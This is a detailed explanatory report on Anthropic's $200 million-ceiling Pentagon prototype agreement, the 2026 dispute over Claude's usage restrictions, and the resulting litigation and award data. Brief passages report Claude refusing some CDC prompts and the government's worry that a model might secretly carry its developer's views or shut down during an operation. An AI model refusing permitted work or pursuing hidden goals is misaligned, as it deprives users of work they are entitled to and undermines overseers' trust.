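# Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and the 2026 dispute over its terms

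## The two parties and the dispute in outline

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Within a few months the two sides were arguing about the terms on which the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets it exclude a supplier from certain systems and contracts, and by late April it had cancelled the agreement. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. The litigation was still going on in November 2026.

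Most of the detailed public record comes from those lawsuits. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita F. Lin issued on 27 August. Neither side disputed the facts it sets out, except where she noted otherwise. Those facts are established for the purposes of that case, but many rest on declarations that Anthropic filed and the government did not rebut.

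### Anthropic and Claude

Anthropic is an AI developer in San Francisco, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of its founders. It is legally a public-benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed that April in the federal appeals court in Washington, quotes the Delaware statute that defines the term, which says such a corporation must aim "to produce a public benefit" and operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner". Anthropic sells products for profit and has shareholders, but its directors must weigh the shareholders' financial interest against the stated public benefit, which gives them more room than most directors have to turn down profitable business. Anthropic relied on this in the dispute, telling the California court that dropping its remaining limits on Claude "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

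Throughout the contract dispute, Anthropic was a private company, and Google and Amazon Web Services each held at least a tenth of its stock. It went public in November 2026, pricing its shares at $83 on 18 November for a Nasdaq listing (Anthropic, 2026) and announcing two days later that the sale had closed (Anthropic, 2026). The sale covered 1.127 billion shares, some of them sold by existing holders, for a total of about $93.5 billion.

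Claude is a large language model, a program that has learned patterns of language from enormous amounts of data and uses them to answer what a user types (the "prompt"). It can summarise, analyse, write and produce computer code. Programmers do not write its answers in advance, and nobody can fully predict them. A model's output may differ from what its developers intended or repeat mistaken judgments from its training data. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security in this respect than any other "black box" AI model.

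Such a model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, like a search engine, a database or other programs, and lets it act on the user's behalf. An analyst who pastes in ten reports and asks for a summary is using Claude as a chatbot. If the analyst instead asks Claude to find the relevant reports, check them against a database and file the result, Claude is working as an agent, and it may take many steps before anyone checks its work. Judge Lin noted that the risk of error grows as human supervision shrinks. Anthropic objected to Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare partly because it held that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake would do.

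### The Department of War and its AI office

The Department of War, or DoW, is the US Department of Defense, which an executive order gave this name in September 2025. The older name dates from a 1949 statute and was still the only one in use when Anthropic won its award. Both parties wrote "Department of War" in their court papers, and Judge Lin followed them. Pete Hegseth heads the department as Secretary of War. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, handled the negotiations with Amodei.

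The award came from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office that brings data and AI tools into use across the department. CDAO was only one of several routes between Anthropic and the military. Before it made any award, defence users were already using Claude through "partner platforms", which are other companies' products that include Anthropic's model. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir makes for sorting and analysing intelligence. In these arrangements, the government contracts with the platform company, the prime contractor, and Anthropic is a supplier to that company.

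The 2025 agreement was separate from the military's use of Claude. Cancelling the agreement did not remove Claude from Palantir's software, and the Pentagon kept using Claude for months afterwards.

### Claude Gov and the usage policy

Most national security users work with Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for them. Judge Lin described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude, and Claude Gov differs in all three.

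The first layer is training. Anthropic trains its models to follow human values and intentions, which also teaches the commercial model to decline some requests. According to Anthropic's brief, that model may refuse to work with classified material, so the company trained Claude Gov to handle such material better. The second layer is monitoring. Anthropic's safeguards on the commercial model can detect activity the company considers harmful as it happens, and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot change what the model does. Anthropic cannot see the scores.

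The last layer is the usage policy, the contractual rules on what a customer may not do with Claude. Anthropic has never supplied a model to any customer without one. In the military's case, the companies running the partner platforms agreed to the policy, which had a special government addendum. By January 2026 this version was looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always contained the two restrictions.

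A usage policy is a contractual limit rather than a technical one, and much of the later argument was about that difference. A technical limit works inside the software, where the model refuses a request or a filter blocks the answer. A contractual limit is a promise, and the software runs as before if the customer breaks it. Judge Lin found that the policy was purely contractual for the Pentagon's use of Claude. Once the department or a prime contractor has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. It also cannot read the prompts, so it might well never find out if a military unit used Claude for mass surveillance. Nor can it send out a patch, because changing a Claude model means training a replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it in operations.

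The other kind of limit affected a civilian agency in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency had the commercial model, presumably with its usual caution about dangerous biology still in place. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to get the agency suitable access. The government's lawyers repeatedly raised the episode in court, but Judge Lin saw nothing in the record to suggest that the agency suspected malice or even negligence, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic had handled the problem.

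The distinction leaves one gap, because Anthropic accepts that it can influence a model's behaviour during training, before delivery. The Pentagon argued that the company might secretly build its own moral and policy views into a model at that stage. Judge Lin found no articulable basis for believing that it would. The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to the general worry. The majority took seriously the prospect of an over-constrained model shutting down during a military operation, according to a Reuters story in Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

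### Government work before the award

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By that November, Anthropic had partnered with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which already sold approved services to the government. The Pentagon started using Claude Gov in March 2025, again through partner platforms.

This work led to two kinds of official approval, the first of which covers the product. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole federal government, authorised Claude under FedRAMP, the federal programme for vetting cloud services. Claude qualified at the programme's High level and at the Pentagon's own Impact Levels 4 and 5. These are the highest levels for unclassified information, including "controlled" information, which is not secret but which officials may not share freely.

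Classified work needs the second kind of approval, which concerns the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the part of the Pentagon that vets contractors, granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. Judge Lin did not date the clearance, but she found that the usage restrictions were in force when it was granted. Anthropic's lawyers say some of its staff also received personal clearances.

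Judge Lin took this history as a sign that the Pentagon had not regarded the restrictions as a security risk. The clearance alone seems to us weak support for that, because such vetting is mainly about a company's ownership, staff and ability to keep secrets, and has little to do with contract terms. The department's conduct as a customer is better evidence. It took Claude on these terms and, by Anthropic's account, kept expanding its use, and its own records contain no finding of a supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026. The judge said the restrictions had been accepted for two years, though Anthropic's lawyers claimed only "more than a year".

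The quality of the product was not at issue either. Anthropic says that, outside the talks over the restrictions, it heard only praise from its government customers. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth spoke of Claude's "exquisite capabilities" when he met Amodei in February 2026. The government did not contest her description of the meeting.

The CDAO award came the month after the FedRAMP authorisation. In August 2025 Anthropic and GSA also announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

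### The dispute by date

Hegseth designated Anthropic twice, under two different statutes, which is why the court rulings below can look contradictory. One designation applies to the Pentagon's national security systems, and Anthropic challenged it, along with the president's ban, before Judge Lin in California. Challenges under the other statute go straight to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, and neither court was reviewing the other's decision.

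- 14 July 2025: CDAO announces the two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million.
- Autumn 2025: in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, the Pentagon demands a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dates the demand to September.
- January 2026: Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause into every DoW contract for AI services, and the talks stall, although Amodei and Michael go on trading emails and draft wording until 4 March.
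- 24 February 2026: Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause.
- 27 February 2026: Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, 73 minutes before the deadline. Hegseth announces a supply chain risk designation about an hour later.
- 3 March 2026: the date on the formal notices of both designations, which reach Anthropic the next day. It files its two lawsuits on 9 March.
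- 26 March 2026: Judge Lin temporarily blocks the ban and the designation before her.
- April 2026: the D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the other designation while it hears the case. Anthropic's brief of 22 April records that Hegseth has cancelled the 2025 agreement.
- 27 August 2026: Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- 25 September 2026: the D.C. Circuit upholds the designation before it by two votes to one.
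- 5 October 2026: the BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relays the story and adds that the department had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was in too many of its systems.
- 13 October 2026: Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged that it would probably agree.

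## How the agreement was awarded

On 14 July 2025 CDAO (2025) announced awards to four American AI companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Three of the awards were new, but OpenAI (2025) had already announced its own on 16 June, as the first project of its new business serving government. The next day a CDAO official promised partnerships with other "frontier AI" companies, those with the most advanced models, "in the coming weeks", according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025).

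CDAO appears to have run all four awards as one programme, because their numbers are consecutive. The U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the department's daily list of large awards, lists Anthropic's agreement as HQ0883-25-9-0014 and Google's as HQ0883-25-9-0013. OpenAI's ends in 0012, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a page on a commercial site that republishes federal award data. The last number, 0015, went to AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco. The department's notice does not mention xAI, but CDAO named only four winners, so AIQ Phase must have signed for xAI.

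The sources disagree about the length of Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic called it a two-year agreement in its announcement, and Judge Lin used the same figure, but the department's notice gave an estimated completion date of July 2026, only a year away. The award data support the two-year term. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* shows a term from 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2027, in an entry last changed in August 2025, months before the dispute became public. OpenAI's agreement started with a one-year term, which a later amendment doubled. A similar change may explain the date in the department's notice, though no public document confirms this.

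CDAO said it made the awards so that the department would gain more experience with the best commercial models and the companies would learn what national security work requires. Both aims fitted its "commercial-first" approach, which starts from products that companies already sell instead of commissioning new ones. CDAO had only recently taken this step with generative AI. According to Breaking Defense, a CDAO task force spent almost 18 months studying whether the technology was reliable enough, and approved it, with many precautions, only in December 2024.

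CDAO may also have had its own position in mind. In June 2025 it had important posts vacant after the change of administration, and Breaking Defense mentioned rumours that the Pentagon might cut the office or merge it with others. In its July statement, CDAO said it had used its "organic acquisition authority", which appears to mean that its own contracting staff made the awards. An earlier CDAO briefing, which includes a procurement forecast for 2023-24, already listed setting up an "organic contracting capability" among the office's priorities.

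Anthropic gave broader reasons, writing that democracies must keep their technological lead to guard against misuse of AI by authoritarian states. It also listed its "strict usage policies" as one reason Claude was "uniquely suited for sensitive national security applications". About two months later, according to Anthropic's timeline, the Pentagon was asking it to give up those policies.

### What a prototype other transaction agreement is

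The department's notice calls the award a "prototype, other transaction agreement". The name comes from Congress, which defined the category as transactions other than contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. CDAO itself referred to "contract awards", and the agreement is a contract in the everyday sense, since it binds both sides. But it is not legally a procurement contract, and most of the rules for procurement contracts do not apply to it.

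The notice cites no statute. The Pentagon's power to make prototype agreements of this type comes from section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. A project qualifies if it is directly relevant to making the department's personnel more effective or to improving its equipment and systems. Under a definition that Congress added in December 2022, a prototype project can be a proof of concept, a new business process, agile software development or a demonstration that something is useful in operations. It can also be "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", the description that best fits Claude. Adapting Anthropic's existing model to a military task and testing whether it worked would be enough to qualify.

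The law also limits who may take part. At least one of four conditions must hold:

- a "nontraditional defense contractor" or a nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent;
- every significant participant outside the government is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- the agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

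A nontraditional contractor is, roughly, a company of any size that has done no defence work in the past year under the government's full cost accounting standards, the detailed bookkeeping rules that large weapons makers have to follow. HigherGov's award data list Anthropic as a large business and show significant nontraditional participation and no outside funding, so Anthropic evidently qualified under the first condition.

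If the department expects to spend between $100 million and $500 million on a prototype project, including all options, the head of the contracting activity must find in writing that the project meets the conditions on participation and that using this authority is essential to the project's success. Until December 2024, a more senior official, the agency's senior procurement executive, made that decision. The change let the contracting office making an award also approve it, and the notice for Anthropic's award names CDAO as the contracting activity. The agreement should have needed such a finding because its stated value is $200 million, but neither CDAO nor the department has published one.

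The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for buying goods and services, does not apply, and neither do the standard clauses it puts into contracts. The Contract Disputes Act, which governs how contractors and agencies resolve claims against each other, does not apply either. The department must still use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable", and the ethics rules for federal procurement still cover the officials and companies involved. Agreements that provide for more than $5 million in payments must normally let the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, examine the company's records, with exceptions for companies that have not recently given the government audit access.

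Procurement contracts, grants and software licences are more familiar arrangements. Under an ordinary procurement contract, an agency buys something for its own use, and the FAR supplies many of the terms. A grant supports work that serves a public purpose, such as university research, and the agency does not expect to receive a product. A software licence gives permission to use a program on stated conditions, either on its own or as part of a larger deal. The military's use of Claude inside other companies' software depended on this kind of permission. The 2025 agreement was for developing and testing something, and it presumably had to include some permission to use Claude as well, but what that permission allowed is not public.

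### From prototype to production

A prototype agreement can lead to a much larger deal. Section 4022 allows the department to award a follow-on production contract or transaction, which puts the results of a successful prototype into continued or wider use. No new competition is needed if the department used competitive procedures to choose the original participants and they completed the prototype successfully. Since December 2022, the department has not had to mention a possible follow-on award in the original call for proposals.

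For example, CDAO might pay for a pilot in which Claude helps a logistics command find errors in its supply records. If the pilot succeeded, the department could buy the tool for every command from Anthropic without letting rivals bid. It could use either another flexible agreement or an ordinary contract for that purchase. This prospect could have made the award more valuable to Anthropic than the prototype money alone, although the law does not require the department to go on to production.

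For follow-on deals above $100 million, a senior official must also find in writing that using the authority is essential to meet critical national security objectives, and must notify the defence committees in Congress. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is one of the few officials who can do so. Emil Michael held that post and was also negotiating with Amodei over Claude's terms of use.

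Anthropic does not appear to have reached that stage. No public document shows that the department found that Anthropic had successfully completed a prototype before Hegseth cancelled the agreement. Without that finding, the department could not use this route to give Anthropic a production deal.

### How CDAO chose the four companies

The award data list Anthropic's agreement as "competed" and record that CDAO used a "program solicitation", a general call for proposals, but don't identify the call. The field for the number of bidders reads "not applicable", and OpenAI's entry has the same codes. The data contain almost nothing else about the competition.

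One public call, CDAO's *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area*, fits the awards reasonably well. It invited companies to submit five-minute video pitches from 1 May 2025, with awards to be made on a rolling basis from the same month. The call ran through the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, a "long-term, open call solicitation" that covers prototypes among other things, according to the official notice reproduced in SamSearch's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace*. It asked for general-purpose AI platforms and for applications in both "warfighting" and "enterprise" work, terms that also appear in the notices of all four awards.

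The dollar amounts are harder to match. CDAO expected to award about $50 million in total under the call in the 2025 fiscal year, but the four agreements had a combined ceiling of $800 million. The awards would fit the estimate if CDAO was counting only the funds it committed at the start, which were about $2 million per company, or $8 million in all. The call does not name the four companies, and the announcements do not mention the call, so the link is plausible but unconfirmed.

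Planning for the awards had begun well before May. Glenn Parham, who was CDAO's technical lead for generative AI, told NBC News that it started in October 2024, after President Joe Biden issued an order on AI and national security. According to NBC News' *Musk's xAI was a late addition*, the plans at first centred on established companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Both already had relationships with the military and had taken their software through a government approval process that lasted more than a year. This suggests that Anthropic was a favoured candidate from early on, but it does not show that the later competition was a sham, because an agency may talk to likely suppliers before it invites proposals. OpenAI's award came less than seven weeks after the pitch window opened, which would be very fast for a contest with no earlier planning.

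Nearly all the public criticism concerned xAI. Parham said that there had been no discussions with the company by the time he left in March 2025, and that its inclusion "kind of came out of nowhere". Days before the July announcement, xAI's chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the award "wrong" and "dangerous". In September Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth to ask whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, and what work xAI would do. She argued that the circumstances raised the question of "inappropriate or undue consideration" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"*, 2025).

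The Pentagon told NBC News that several frontier models had produced "questionable outputs" and that it would manage the risks during the prototype phase. Each company would first spend several weeks with the department working out which problems to tackle, and would need approval to run its models on each government network. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also saw a case for including xAI, arguing that the department gains from working with as many organisations as possible. CDAO did not answer NBC's written questions about why it had chosen xAI.

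Parham worked on the programme for about five months and left before CDAO made its choices, so he could say that xAI was absent from the early plans but not why CDAO later chose it. Warren, whose letter relied partly on his statement, asked questions but offered no proof of favouritism. Neither criticised the choice of Anthropic.

The full text of Anthropic's agreement is not public, and CDAO has not said which solicitation it used, how many other companies applied or how it judged them. Some of this may stay secret because the general statute on the Pentagon's other transactions, available from GovInfo, protects certain information from release under public-records law for five years, including proposals from companies competing for such agreements.

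### Why the form mattered in the dispute

No standard clause could settle the dispute over how the military could use Claude. Jessica Tillipman, who runs the government procurement law programme at George Washington University, explained in two articles in March 2026 that the parties to an agreement of this type negotiate its terms themselves. This allows an agency to obtain very broad rights and a company to write in restrictions.

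An ordinary commercial purchase would have started from terms that favoured Anthropic. Under the part of the FAR that covers commercial products, the seller's standard terms apply by default, including its rules on acceptable use. The seller need not grant the government broader rights than other customers get, as Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). The government can ask for more, but the seller has to agree and often expects something in return. A different part of the FAR lets an agency negotiate tailored terms from the beginning, though agencies often avoid it for AI because it is slow. More broadly, Tillipman says that contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time. She seems clearly right on the law that Anthropic's position was not new, although many commentators had treated it as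 new.

Ordinary contracts also contain rules for what happens during a dispute. Lawyer Roland Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* quotes the standard clause, which defence contracts under the FAR must include: the contractor "shall proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is resolved. A company that objects to an instruction must keep working and argue about it later, usually over money. Trope's example is Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon contract under which Google used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees asked Google to cancel the work. If the usual defence rules covered that contract, he argues, stopping would probably have breached it and would also have damaged the performance record that officials consult before making new awards. Google finished the work and did not seek a follow-on contract.

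An other transaction does not automatically include these provisions. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that the parties may copy the standard disputes procedure, termination rights and remedies into their agreement, but nothing requires them to. Since the 2025 agreement is not public, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had promised to keep working during a dispute, or what the Pentagon could do if it stopped.

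Data rights raise a similar problem. The Pentagon has long worried about depending on a single supplier for repairs and upgrades. Trope cites a 2006 report in which government auditors found that the Army and Air Force had too few rights to the technical data for several systems, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, and so had less freedom to change how they maintained them. In August 2025, a month after the award, the department issued guidance on securing the rights it needs to use, repair and upgrade AI systems. Anthropic had said it would build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning it would train its models further on the department's material. Who would control such a model afterwards, and whether another company could modify it, were matters for negotiation, and the answers are unknown.

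Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon accepted the companies' usage policies when it made the awards. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that "all use cases must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines", and an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that those policies ruled out developing or using weapons. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that the department "had previously agreed to those same conditions", meaning the two restrictions. These are the companies' own accounts, and Anthropic's comes from a lawsuit, but they are still fairly persuasive. OpenAI made its statement publicly at the time of the award, long before the dispute, and Judge Lin found that the military's version of Anthropic's policy had always contained the two restrictions. However, her finding concerns the policy that the partner platforms accepted, and it does not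 settle whether the 2025 agreement repeated those terms.

The form of the agreement mattered less where the military used Claude through Palantir and other partners. Tillipman points out that in such cases a separate commercial agreement between the model's developer and the platform company may set the terms, with different rights for each side. Even a perfectly drafted agreement with CDAO might not have determined what an analyst using Maven could do.

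Neither side sued over the 2025 agreement itself. The claims Judge Lin decided concerned free speech, due process and the limits of the government's statutory powers, not breach of contract.

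## What "up to $200 million" means

The Pentagon could spend at most $200 million under its agreement with Anthropic. When CDAO made the award in July 2025, it committed $1,999,998, about 1% of that maximum. No public document shows that it committed more before Hegseth cancelled the agreement, but the published spending data for Anthropic end in October 2025.

### Ceiling, obligation, payment and revenue

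CDAO could keep adding work to the agreement until the total reached the $200 million ceiling. To go beyond that, it would have needed to change the agreement or make a new award. A ceiling doesn't set money aside, so unless the agreement also guarantees a minimum, the agency can spend far less without breaching it.

An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, and it sets aside money that Congress has already provided. Agencies often obligate money in stages, partly because federal law generally bars officials from committing funds before Congress has appropriated them. The Pentagon's first obligation to Anthropic came from its research and development budget for the 2025 fiscal year. If the agency doesn't need some of the money, it can cancel that part of the obligation.

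The department described Anthropic's award as a "fixed amount" agreement, under which a company ordinarily receives set sums after it delivers agreed results, whatever they cost to produce.

Revenue is what the company records in its own accounts. Under American accounting rules, a company generally records revenue as it delivers the work, whether the customer pays before or after delivery.

Suppose an agency signs an agreement with a $200 million ceiling and obligates $2 million for a pilot project, which pays $500,000 at each of four milestones. By the end of the year, the company has reached three milestones and the agency has paid for two. The ceiling and the obligation haven't changed, but the agency has paid $1 million and the company has recorded $1.5 million in revenue. If the agency then pays for the third milestone and cancels the fourth, the company will have earned $1.5 million,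 or 0.75% of the ceiling. If the pilot goes well instead, the agency might add a $10 million project, which would raise the obligation to $12 million and leave room for another $188 million of work.

Federal award data also show some of these distinctions. HigherGov's *Delivery Order HC105023D0002-HC105025F0041* covers a cloud services order that began in August 2025. The government had obligated $557,000. The "current award", the part already ordered, was $1.6 million. The "potential award" was $6.8 million, which the order could reach if it ran to its last possible date in December 2028. All three figures accurately describe the order, but none shows how much the company had received.

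### What the Pentagon committed to each company

CDAO committed the same amount to all four companies. The U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) gives OpenAI's agreement "a value of $200,000,000" and records $1,999,998 obligated at the time of award. The department's July notice lists the same two figures for each of Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase does business as xAI, according to xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*.

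Federal award data is the best public source on what happened after the awards. The table combines the two notices with HigherGov's entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (*Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590013*) and xAI (*Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590015*).

| Company | Ceiling | Obligated at award | Total obligated in the award data | "Potential award" in the same data | End of term |
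|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million (June 2026) | $1,999,999 | 15 June 2027 |
| Anthropic | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million (October 2025) | $1,999,998 | 14 July 2027 |
| Google | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million (October 2025) | $1,999,998 | 14 July 2027 |
| xAI | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million (October 2025) | $1,999,998 | 14 July 2027 |

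OpenAI's entry is the most useful because it covers the longest period. Officials last changed it on 31 March 2026, by which time they had raised the potential award by one dollar. Halfway through the two-year term, the total obligated was still $2.0 million. This is indirect evidence about Anthropic, since CDAO could have given one company more work than another, but it suggests that CDAO was slow to commit money under these ceilings, even for a company that had announced a new Pentagon deal when Anthropic's talks collapsed.

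No figure for payments to any of the four companies appears to be public, and HigherGov's entries list only obligations. If CDAO added no funds after October 2025, Anthropic received at most $1,999,998 under the agreement. It may have received less, depending on how much work it had finished when Hegseth cancelled the agreement.

The revenue that Anthropic recorded from the agreement is also unknown. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, must include audited accounts. But accounting rules require a company to report a single customer's revenue separately only when that customer supplies at least a tenth of the total, so an agreement worth about $2 million would not normally get its own line in the accounts of a company as large as Anthropic.

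Oddly, HigherGov describes Anthropic's agreement as "worth up to $1,999,998", about a hundredth of the $200 million in the Pentagon's notice. The potential award for the cloud order was much larger than the sum obligated because it included work the government might order later. In Anthropic's entry, the two amounts are the same, and HigherGov lists the agreement as "100% funded".

Officials may have entered only the first commitment and left out the ceiling. Or the first $2 million may have been the only work the parties had priced. In that case, CDAO had no options to buy more from Anthropic at agreed prices, and the two sides would have had to negotiate each further project. The second explanation seems likelier, because all four entries follow the same pattern, and when officials revised OpenAI's figure they added a dollar and still left out the ceiling. But one office created the entries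 for Anthropic, Google and xAI, and it may have filled in the field the same way each time. Only the unpublished text of the agreement could settle this.

### Why an agency sets a high ceiling

A high ceiling lets an agency add work without making a new award. CDAO had good reason to want this in July 2025, because it had not yet decided what the companies would do. If a pilot led to a second project, CDAO could agree on the project with the company and obligate the money, whereas with a $2 million ceiling it would have had to raise the limit first.

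Ordinary defence contracts often work this way too. On the day of OpenAI's award, the Air Force announced a contract with a $2.18 billion ceiling to replace the avionics in its T-6A training aircraft, and obligated $8.8 million, or 0.4%. The Navy announced a contract worth up to $467 million for aircraft research and testing and obligated nothing, because it would commit money with each order. On the day of Anthropic's award, the Air Force obligated $15,000 on a $464 million contract for maintaining Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma. These are procurement contracts, under which an agency places orders as needs arise. Their legal form differs from that of Anthropic's contract, but their ceilings also leave room for work not yet ordered.

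An agency that knows exactly what it is buying can commit the whole price at once. In the July notice, the Army awarded a $9,972,000 contract to renovate buildings at a military base in New Jersey and obligated the full amount. Such an award is worth the figure in the headline, barring later changes. Both kinds of award appear in the same daily list, each with a single dollar figure near the start of its entry, which helps explain why reporters confuse them.

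The $200 million ceiling is weak evidence of how much CDAO expected to buy from Anthropic. CDAO set the same ceiling for four companies with different products and different experience of military work, and careful estimates of what each would do are unlikely to have produced four identical numbers. Expected spending above $100 million on a prototype project requires an extra written finding, so CDAO presumably thought the extra room was worth the paperwork. A large round number also makes for a better announcement, although nothing public shows that this affected the choice.

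### "Won $200 million"

The companies described the awards accurately. Anthropic announced an agreement "with a $200 million ceiling", OpenAI had used the same words a month earlier, and Kelly (2025), writing for Google's public sector business, called Google's award a "$200 million-ceiling contract". CDAO also used the word "ceiling". The department's contract notice was less clear. It listed the "value" of each agreement as $200 million and gave the amount the department had obligated only later in the entry.

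Headlines often dropped the "up to." *Pentagon awards Anthropic $200 million AI contract for national security* (2025), an Investing.com story, says "worth up to $200 million" in its first sentence but omits "up to" from its title. By contrast, Breaking Defense's story on OpenAI's award reported both the maximum and the "just under $2 million" that the government had obligated.

The record shows that the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to Anthropic. Anthropic would have "won $200 million" in 2025 only if the Pentagon had committed the full sum or guaranteed that it would spend it. The unpublished contract text could in theory contain a larger guarantee, but the government must record a binding promise to pay as an obligation, and the data show no larger obligation. Anthropic also has not sued for the rest of the $200 million, as a company might if the government had promised it.

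Beyond the first $2 million, Anthropic won an agreement to which CDAO could quickly add work, and the chance of a follow-on production contract. In one such contract, listed in the June notice, the Navy gave the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton up to $96 million, without competition, to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners after a prototype project. The Navy had obligated $30 million of that, about 15 times CDAO's first commitment to Anthropic.

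### "Lost $200 million"

Reports of the dispute in 2026 used the same figure. When the Pentagon was still threatening to cancel, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) described the contract as "valued at up to $200 million". Less than two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled "a $200 million contract" with Anthropic. A reader could easily take this to mean the company had lost $200 million.

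That would be true only if Anthropic had received nothing so far and was on course to receive the full amount. At the end of February 2026, the agreement had less than 17 months left. If CDAO had not added to its first commitment by then, it would have had to commit another $198 million in that time to reach the ceiling. Such a jump looks unlikely, because the total for OpenAI's agreement was still $2.0 million in June 2026. As far as the record shows, the unpaid part of CDAO's commitment to Anthropic was no more than about $2 million.

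Anthropic's larger loss was in business it might otherwise have won. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, told the court he expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. Annual recurring revenue is a yearly rate, calculated from what customers are paying or have agreed to pay for continuing services, while the $200 million ceiling limited total spending over the life of one agreement. Ramasamy's figure also covered several contracts, including some Anthropic had not yet signed, and he gave it in support of a lawsuit in which a larger loss would help Anthropic's case. It is still better evidence than the ceiling of what Anthropic stood to lose from the Pentagon's business, because it was an executive's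 forecast of actual sales.

Anthropic also told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. That estimate assumed the supply chain risk designation and related bans would stand in full, preventing the company from doing any business with federal agencies or defence contractors. Most of that loss would have come from customers who had no part in the 2025 agreement. Anthropic could have kept selling to them if the agreement alone had been cancelled.

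## What work the agreement covered

Under the 2025 agreement, Anthropic was to work out with the Pentagon where Claude could help and then build prototypes. No public document shows that it delivered a prototype. The military got the copies of Claude it used, including those on classified networks, through other companies' contracts, of which Palantir's is the best documented.

### The stated scope

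The statement of work, which would list what Anthropic had to do, is not public. When OpenAI won its matching agreement in June 2025, DefenseScoop noted that the Pentagon gave no details of the planned capabilities or the missions they would serve. The Pentagon gave no more detail about Anthropic's agreement. Only three short descriptions are available, from Anthropic, CDAO and the court in California, and all are broad enough to cover almost anything the department might do with a language model.

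Anthropic said it would "prototype frontier AI capabilities that advance U.S. national security". For example, it might have trained a copy of Claude further on intelligence reports in a language the model handled badly, then had a dozen analysts spend three months comparing the copy's translations with their own.

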